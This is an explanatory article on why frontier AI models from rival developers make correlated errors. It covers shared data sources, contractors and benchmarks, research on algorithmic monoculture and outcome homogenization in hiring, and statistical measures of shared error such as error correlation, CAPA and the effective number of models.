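# Shared contractors, training methods, datasets and benchmarks as common causes of error in frontier AI models

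## How frontier models are built and where their developers draw on the same sources

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of releases, lists new flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released within ten days of one another, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. These rival companies each train their models with their own staff and guard the weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how a model responds.

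From the outside, the models look like separate sources of judgment, and people use them that way. Someone who asks one chatbot whether two medicines interact may put the same question to a competitor's. A software company may have one developer's model check code that another developer's model wrote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumption behind these habits, that differences in training data, design and provider should keep models from all behaving alike.

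When models from two developers give the same answer, how much the second model should add to a person's confidence depends on how each model could have gone wrong. That depends in turn on what each developer used to build its model.

### From raw text to a finished model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and coding conventions, along with many of the mistakes that recur in the text. Most of the text comes from the public web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both report more than 10 trillion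 tokens in total and list Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a source. Each company also collects web pages with its own crawler and adds private datasets from third parties, conversations from some of its users, and synthetic data (material that AI models generated). Anthropic bought physical texts as well.

Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Commercial developers tend to publish what it includes but not the order of the steps, so the clearest account of the order comes from open models, whose developers publish it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one such sequence, which has three phases: supervised examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

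Developers need a supervised phase because a pretrained model only continues text. A user who types a question may get five more questions back, since the web is full of lists of questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model on the pairs, still by next-token prediction, until it responds the same way. People write some of these examples and models write others. Developers get help with this work from human-data contractors, firms that recruit people to write, rate or check material for training and testing AI models. OpenAI reports that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that it worked with experienced professionals on examples of real knowledge work. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions data from contractors. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for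 its model Muse Spark, mentions outside vendors who curate and enrich the data, and AI models that generated "ideal responses". None of the three companies ties this work to a single phase of training, and the same suppliers may well serve several.

For many requests no one response is correct, and a developer can more easily find out which of two responses people prefer. Preference training uses such comparisons. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that learns from the ratings to score answers. The developer then adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The comparisons come from human raters or from AI models standing in for them. Anthropic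 engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran on it.)

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters' opinions with a fixed program that checks, for example, whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. The developer needs a large stock of tasks with reliable checks. The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* takes them from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH, two well-known sets of mathematics problems, and from prompts with instructions that a program can verify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving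 and theorem-proving.

Evaluation is the last stage, although in practice it runs alongside the others. Developers test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Academics, nonprofit groups and companies write them, and developers publish the scores at release. Google DeepMind also ran evaluations throughout Gemini 3 Pro's training to monitor its progress. Developers can act on the scores they see during training, so a benchmark may shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data.

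Benchmark questions sometimes do enter training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a correction about its training on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic first reported using only the public training set, then explained that it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The correction does not undermine the reported scores, which came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had kept out of training.

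### Three reasons for the same answer

Two models may agree because both are right, and this accounts for much of the agreement between accurate models. To test whether errors are correlated, Kim and colleagues therefore look at the questions that both models get wrong.

A model can also pick up errors from a rival's model if its developer trains it on text that the rival's model wrote. If both models then give the same wrong answer, the error has a single source. OpenAI reports that it used third-party models, which it does not name, to generate some of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data, so Astra could have picked up errors this way.

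The remaining possibility is that both models inherited the same fault from a third source. Similarly, two thermometers from different manufacturers can both read two degrees too high because both were calibrated against the same faulty standard, even though neither thermometer affects the other. Someone who compares them will see that they agree and wrongly conclude that the reading is correct. A third thermometer calibrated against that standard wouldn't reveal the error, but testing them in melting ice would, because its temperature doesn't depend on anyone's calibration.

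A common cause is a factor that influences two or more models and so makes their errors coincide, although the models don't influence each other. A faulty standard has this effect on the instruments calibrated against it. For AI models, the common cause might be a false claim on a web page that two developers both collected, a rating guideline that rewards confident answers over careful ones, or a wrong entry in the answer key of a popular benchmark. If two developers both train on the output of a third company's model, that model is also a common cause, even though each developer has copied from it directly.

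A user who sees only the two answers cannot tell these cases apart, though the answers' value as evidence differs a lot between them. Suppose each of two models is wrong on 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one model doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If every error comes from a shared fault, both are wrong on the same 10%. Testing each model separately would not reveal which case holds, because each model's error rate is 10% in both.

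Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI models that write, defend and attack software, gives the general rule for a model that makes a flaw and another that should catch it. It carries over to any two models that answer the same questions:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models' chances of error rise and fall together from question to question. It is zero when their errors are independent and nine percentage points in the worst case above, the difference between 1% and 10%.

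Ghanem builds on work by Eckhardt and Lee about computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They argued that the covariance between the programs' errors tends to be positive even when the teams share nothing, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two models never err on four-fifths of the questions and err half the time, independently, on the rest. Each is wrong on 10% of all questions, and both are wrong on a quarter of the hard fifth, which is 5% of all questions. This overlap arises without any shared contractor, dataset or benchmark, so a count of joint failures cannot by itself show that any of these is the cause.

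We can also use the same figures to answer the question about belief. Two models agree on a yes-or-no question whenever both are right or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer.

| How the errors arise | Both wrong | Both right | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 81% | 98.8% |
| Independently, apart from a fifth of questions that are hard for both | 5% | 85% | 94.4% |
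| Entirely from shared faults | 10% | 90% | 90% |

A person who trusts one model at 90% can therefore raise their confidence to almost 99% when an independent second model agrees, but has no reason to raise it if the second model errs on exactly the same questions as the first. Real pairs of models presumably fall between these two cases. Independent agreement is more persuasive on questions with many possible answers, because two models that err separately will seldom give the same wrong answer. A shared fault removes that advantage if it pushes both models towards the same wrong answer.

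Independence is therefore a property of a pair of models, as Ghanem stresses. A model may be a good check on a second model and a poor check on a third, and its own accuracy doesn't determine which. Ghanem also expects shared inputs to do more harm than difficulty alone, because two models with the same background tend to treat the same things as normal, so one is likely to miss the mistakes the other is likely to make. For the full chain of building, defending and testing software, he presents this as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

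### Where rival developers meet

Four shared inputs could carry the same fault into several companies' models. Human-data contractors can supply the same workers, or give workers the same instructions, for more than one developer. Preference-training methods can push models towards the same habits even when the raters differ. Public data brings the same web pages, and now the same machine-written text, into pretraining. Benchmarks give developers the same targets and the same errors in the answer key. Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm or on algorithms with the same components, covers this kind of dependence more generally.

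Switching vendors removes only some of what two models have in common. According to Ghanem, a model from a different vendor usually has a different training procedure and perhaps a different lineage, but its training text is typically much the same.

Outsiders can't easily establish how much the inputs overlap. Developers' contracts with their data suppliers are private, and the training summaries that European law now requires developers to publish don't name the suppliers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is typical. In the field for private third-party datasets that are publicly known, Google answers that none of them are. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries from A+ to F, and the last column below shows its grades, taken from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

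| Developer and model | Large public datasets it names | How it describes outside suppliers of data | AIAL's grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | "vendors", third parties | C+, D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | third parties | C, D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | None | third parties | C+, C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | "external vendor networks", third parties | C, D+ |
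| xAI, Grok 4.5 | None | "contractors", third parties | C, C |

Common Crawl's archive comes in dated versions. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most of the providers that mention Common Crawl do not specify which version they used, and that no provider had listed the particular websites its own crawlers visit. Two developers that both name Common Crawl have probably trained on many of the same pages, but the summaries don't give enough detail to work out how many.

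Outsiders also cannot easily see how far training data overlaps with benchmarks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. It ranked training data among the most opaque subjects and found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. Some of this secrecy is a choice, since IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index, where the average was about 40. But people who ask a second chatbot for confirmation don't usually have IBM's models in mind, and public information about the companies they do have in mind remains limited. OpenAI's "vendors" and Meta's "external vendor networks" could be largely the same firms or have none in common, and readers cannot tell which from the two summaries.

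## Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization

Most research on algorithmic monoculture concerns hiring and lending, where a few vendors sell screening software to many employers and banks. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Similarly, employers who all rank applicants with one algorithm can all make the same mistake at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an accurate algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even if conditions never change, whereas the farming analogy suggests that sharing helps in normal times and does serious harm only when conditions change.

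### How a better ranking can leave every firm worse off

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true worth that is the same for both firms and that neither can observe. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm from an outside vendor. The two firms' evaluators make independent errors, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

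The effect can occur with just three candidates, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. This example isn't from Kleinberg and Raghavan, but its figures follow from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they analyse. In that model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for a firm's own evaluator and 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the expected worth of the person a firm hires, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

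| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.641 | 0.619 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each gets a hire quality of 0.619, although each would have got 0.621 if both had kept their own evaluators. A firm that goes back to its evaluator alone drops to 0.614.

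When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gains and the firm that hires second loses. The first firm's expected hire improves from 0.714 to 0.739. The second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, whose expected worth is 0.500, no better than a random pick from the original three candidates. If both firms had used their own evaluators instead, the second firm would have had an independent chance of spotting a good candidate that the first had passed over, and its expected hire would have been worth 0.527. The second firm therefore loses slightly more than the first gains.

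Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate two firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them worse off overall. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first in either one is still better on average than the candidate ranked second. The second is that a firm that hires second does better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. The Mallows model of rankings always meets both conditions, but some other models don't. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model, it makes no difference whether the firms share an algorithm.

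The losses they calculate are also small. In one of their cases, with three candidates, the firms' total falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms do better by sharing it. Raghavan helped to prove that sharing an algorithm can make firms worse off, but Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that real evaluators do not err independently. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates, and developers of separate algorithms tend to train them on overlapping data. The more the alternatives already err together, the less firms lose by sharing one algorithm.

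### Measuring how often every system fails the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied how monoculture can harm firms, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied its effects on applicants. They widened the definition of monoculture from decision-makers who use exactly the same algorithm to include those whose algorithms share components, such as training data or an underlying model. Only the wider definition covers rival frontier developers, who each train their own model.

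Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common parts will more often fail the same people. They call this outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio:

H = P(every system fails the person) / [P(system 1 fails) × P(system 2 fails) × … × P(system k fails)]

The numerator of H is the observed rate of joint failure, termed "systemic failure", and the denominator is the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be under independence, and a higher ratio means the systems fail the same people more often. In the previous section's examples of two models that each err on 10% of questions, H is 10 when all the errors come from shared faults and 5 when the same questions are merely hard for both models. A high ratio therefore doesn't by itself support the component-sharing hypothesis.

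*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares observed and expected failures for commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ on eleven datasets, with three systems on each. On RAFDB, a set of photographs of faces, the systems had to name the emotion and were wrong on 28.3%, 34.3% and 38.8% of the images. If they had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on 3.8% of the images (0.283 × 0.343 × 0.388). They were all wrong on 15.2%, so H is about 4. The ratios for this dataset and four of the others are calculated from the error rates the paper reports.

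| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotions in faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4.0 |
| DIGIT, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| IMDB, sentiment of reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of reviews | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
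| FLUENT, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |

The ratio is hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate systems because its denominator shrinks so quickly as the systems improve. A ratio of 260 on FLUENT doesn't mean that its three systems have more in common than those on DIGIT. The rate at which the other two systems both fail when the most accurate one does is steadier, between 32% and 59% in all five rows. So when the most accurate system fails someone, the chance that at least one of the others will work is between 41% and 68%.

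Improvements to individual systems did little to help these people. Toups and colleagues tracked the systems from 2020 to 2022. When one became more accurate, cases that both of its competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. When Amazon's system became more accurate on the WAIMAI dataset, it corrected 78 errors shared by all three systems but introduced 78 new shared errors.

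Systems may all fail on the same cases because those cases are harder, and Toups and colleagues found some support for this. On another set of face images, the systems more often all failed when human annotators disagreed about the emotion shown, but they also all failed on some images that the annotators found clear. They also compared two models with two dermatologists on photographs of skin lesions. Where both dermatologists were right, the models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. The dermatologists, who shared no training data with the models, failed together even more than the models did. Difficulty alone could explain all the joint failures on the eleven datasets only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average, which Toups and colleagues consider extreme. They expected shared components to explain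 some of the joint failures that difficulty does not, but they could not test this because the companies disclosed so little about their systems.

### Experiments that change what the systems share

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested the component-sharing hypothesis directly by building sets of models that differed only in whether they shared training data. They used three datasets common in fairness research: German credit records, a US census survey and data on law students. They trained models for several tasks on each dataset. With the census data, for example, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models for the different tasks either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same size. The researchers repeated this with four types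 of model and averaged each result over 25 runs.

Models trained on the same records generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate records. In some settings, however, separate samples produced as much homogenization or more, although the abstract calls the effect reliable. The models' error rates were almost identical with common and with separate records, so testing each model alone would not have revealed the difference in homogenization. Averaging over racial groups also hid it. On the census data, the ratio stayed close to 1 for groups but was clearly higher for individuals.

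The gap between common and separate records also closed as the samples grew, because two large samples from the same source are nearly interchangeable. If language models behave similarly, two developers who each collect a large sample of the web may end up with the same faults even if they collect different pages.

The experiments with shared foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, supported the hypothesis less. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some classifiers from scratch and built others on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text. For these they used either linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP, or fine-tuning, which allows all of CLIP's weights to change. They expected probing to homogenize outcomes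 most, because the probed classifiers have the most in common, and training from scratch to do so least.

Probing did produce more homogenization than fine-tuning, but the classifiers trained from scratch produced the most. The researchers suggest that these classifiers all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, and that CLIP's much broader training made the other classifiers less prone to this. Sharing a model may therefore have reduced the homogenization caused by sharing a dataset.

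In the text experiments, which adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks, probing again homogenized outcomes most. BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the model's weights unchanged, homogenized them about as much as fine-tuning, which can change every weight. So the proportion of weights two systems share is a poor guide to how often they fail together. All these models are small by current standards, and the experiments are better evidence that sharing can matter than of how much it matters for frontier models.

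### Applicants whom every model rejects

Kim and colleagues studied this in language models. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, then simulated a labour market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would be about 0.3% (0.75^20) if 20 firms chose applicants independently and at random, and 75% if all 20 used the same model.

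Using a variety of models therefore helped a great deal, but far more people got no interview than if the firms had chosen independently. Exclusion was somewhat higher when the firms used only each AI company's latest model. Some of the excluded applicants may have been plainly unsuited to the job, and rejecting them would have been correct, so the 20% is not a rate of shared error.

This problem also affects *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which looked for the stage of training at which models come to agree. The study tested ten open models from ten providers, before and after post-training. In every trial a model chose between two applicants, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date of one of them to signal race, gender and age. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Much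 of the rise probably reflects better judgment, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But they were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants than before post-training, a shift seen in eight of the ten models. For one family, the Olmo models, Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to supervised fine-tuning, which was also the stage that most improved the choice of applicants.

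The best evidence from real hiring comes from a single vendor, pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored the results with a model it had usually built for the particular job. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. The models gave negative recommendations to 41.8% of applications on average. If the recommendations had been independent at that rate, only about 0.02% of these people would have got ten negative ones.

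The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The contrast probably overstates the vendor's effect, though. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants could be rejected everywhere because they were weaker than the rest. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days.

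### When the number of places is fixed

All these exclusion rates depend on firms being free to interview or recommend however many different people their algorithms pick. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that jobs and college places are limited. If 1,000 people apply for 500 places and all the places are filled, 500 people will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm, but monoculture changes which people they are.

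In their model, every firm makes offers to the applicants who score above a cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best. If the firms share one score, anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. If the firms score applicants separately, a person may get only one or two offers and have to settle for a firm they like less. On average, applicants therefore get places they prefer under monoculture. The firms do worse, and so do strong applicants with unlucky scores, because no firm makes them an offer. Under separate scoring, such an applicant needs a high score from only one firm to get an offer. If there are many firms and extreme scoring errors are rare, separate scoring fills almost all the places with the best applicants.

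Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for applicants in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. Applicants who found work got the firms they liked best when every firm used the same language model. The firms did best with each AI developer's latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but accurate enough to make up for the lost variety.

Creel, who helped develop the case against monoculture, holds that the opportunity that matters is being considered by a human recruiter, and that a shared screening algorithm can reduce how many people are considered. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. They conclude that exclusion gives no general reason to prefer separate algorithms.

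### From applicants to questions

The measurements carry over easily from firms and applicants to models and questions. An applicant whom every firm rejects corresponds to a question that every model in a group gets wrong. The share of such questions is the group's all-wrong rate, β, and dividing β by the product of the models' error rates gives H. Failure is easier to establish for questions because a benchmark has an answer key, while people can argue about whether a rejection was a mistake.

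Peng and Garg's defence of monoculture does not apply to model errors. Their argument depends on a fixed number of places, but there is no limit on how many questions a model can answer correctly. One model can learn to answer a question that all the others miss without causing another question to be missed, so a high β has no compensating benefit like the one successful applicants receive.

The loss Kleinberg and Raghavan describe also requires competition. Two people who ask the most accurate model the same question both get its best answer, so neither has to settle for a second choice. Their analysis still applies when someone consults a second model as a check, because an independent evaluation is valuable there. If the first model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the second is right on 85%, with independent errors, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. The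 less accurate model is therefore a better check than one that is also 90% accurate but makes exactly the same errors as the first, because that model's agreement adds no information.

An applicant needs only one acceptance, but a user may need more than one correct model if they can't tell which model is correct. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 pymetrics applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. With enough models, β might also fall close to zero, and a user who went with the majority could still be wrong on many questions. Pooling the answers helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, firms that all used the average of their separate estimates of each candidate hired better than firms that each relied on their own estimate. But the simulated estimates had independent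 errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimates contain.

Unlike rejections, wrong answers can also differ from one another. If two models give different wrong answers to the same question, the user can tell from the disagreement that at least one of them is wrong. β doesn't distinguish this case from agreement on the same wrong answer, so researchers studying shared error also have to record which wrong answer each model gave.

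## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Two models that share many errors can agree less often than two that err independently, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 95% of the time and err independently give the same answer about 90% of the time. Two models that are each right 80% of the time and share many of their errors may agree only 76% of the time. Choosing the pair that agrees less often, in the hope of getting independent errors, would therefore select the pair with shared errors.

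### Five measures of shared error

Suppose the two less accurate models answer 100 questions. Each misses 20, they both miss 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. Both answer 70 correctly, so with those 6 they agree on 76 questions.

Agreement when both are wrong is how often two models give the same wrong answer to the questions they both miss. Here they match on 6 of 10 such questions, or 60%, while models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match on a third. The measure does not reflect how often both models are wrong, so a pair with only 5 shared misses and 3 matching answers also gets 60%.

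For the error correlation, ρ, a researcher marks each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates the two models' marks across the questions. If both models have the same error rate e, the result is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

The numerator is the covariance from the first section, and the denominator is the largest value the covariance can take. In the example, ρ is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.38. Unlike agreement when both are wrong, ρ does not depend on which wrong answers the models gave.

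Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that takes account of both. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.8 for questions both get right plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for matching errors, or 0.653. The observed agreement is 0.76, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often.

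The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Comparing only top answers can hide how similar two models are. If one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers may differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

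The effective number of models translates ρ into a count:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If N estimates have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times the variance of a single estimate's error. Averaging M independent estimates would reduce the variance to 1/M, so the effective number is the M that makes these two expressions equal. For three models with a ρ of 0.77, it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more such models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.77, or about 1.3. The formula is only a rough guide for right-or-wrong answers.

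For two models, the all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that both get wrong. It is the only one of the five measures that extends naturally to groups of any size without averaging over pairs.

| | 95% accurate, independent | 80% accurate, independent | 80% accurate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 65% | 76% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
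| CAPA | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Effective number of models | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All-wrong rate (β) | 0.25% | 4% | 10% |

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using existing answers from two public leaderboards. They took 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covers open models, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that also covers commercial models.

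On HELM, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices, which would have matched less often there because most of the questions had ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

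These baselines assume that each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of real questions. If one of three wrong options accounted for 70% of all errors and the others for 15% each, models with independent errors would still give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, so accurate models may choose them more often. The 60% on HELM is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than a comparison with 33% suggests.

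The averages also include pairs of models with a direct link. Two of Meta's Llama models on HELM, one of which can also process images, agreed on 97% of the questions they both missed, as one would expect if Meta built one from the other. Many of the Hugging Face models are versions of Qwen, Llama or Gemma that other people fine-tuned. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, matched even more closely. Both missed about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related, but a match that close is hard to explain without some direct link.

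A regression shows which pairs of models agree most by predicting each pair's agreement from what the two models have in common and how accurate they are. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for two models of average accuracy with nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
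| Each model that is one standard deviation more accurate than average | about +1.4 | about +5.5 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate, in addition | +2.3 | +2.6 |

On HELM, how often two models make the same mistakes depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Two models of average accuracy from the same company should agree on about 62% of the questions they both miss, while two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average should agree on about 74%. These figures suggest that a user who switches from one company's top model to another's for an independent opinion would gain very little independence.

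The Hugging Face results are less clear-cut. Sharing a company adds more to the rate of shared mistakes than accuracy does, and sharing an architecture adds even more. One likely reason is that a "company" on that leaderboard may be a single person who uploaded several fine-tuned versions of one open model. The models in HELM are more like the ones that users of commercial chatbots choose between.

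The 20 models that rated résumés fit the HELM pattern. Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings of the same résumés from each model's ratings, then correlated the differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for models from different companies and 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. How well a résumé fits a job is partly subjective, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters.

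### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and shared error using CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. For each model, they averaged its CAPA scores with the other models in its band, excluding those from the same developer so that models descended from one another would not distort the result.

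Average similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues do not think difficulty explains the trend.

This result is only partly independent of Kim and colleagues' result, because both groups used the Hugging Face leaderboard. The HELM data are stronger confirmation because they come from a separate leaderboard and include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both studies compare different models rather than following one model as it improves. More accurate models tend to be newer and larger, and their developers may have trained them on more of the same text, so neither study shows that greater capability itself causes models to make the same mistakes.

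Models can fail together less often even as their similarity rises. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20%, with a ρ of 0.3 between them, and their successors each have an error rate of 5%, with a ρ of 0.6. The older models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions, and the newer models on 3.1%. But when one of the older models is wrong, the other is also wrong 44% of the time, compared with 62% for the newer models. The newer models are more reliable, but a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

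### Forecasts of real events

Both leaderboards use exam-style questions with fixed options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. A model's error on each question was the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

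The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models function as a "single oracle with noise". The effective number of 1.2 calculated above is based on the mean correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, but that is the value the effective number approaches as more such models are added, not the value for three.

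Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the models may have learned the outcomes. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78.

A more serious problem is the way the study defines an error. All three models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which is partly unpredictable. If two forecasters each tossed their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%, their forecasts would be unrelated. Yet if half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

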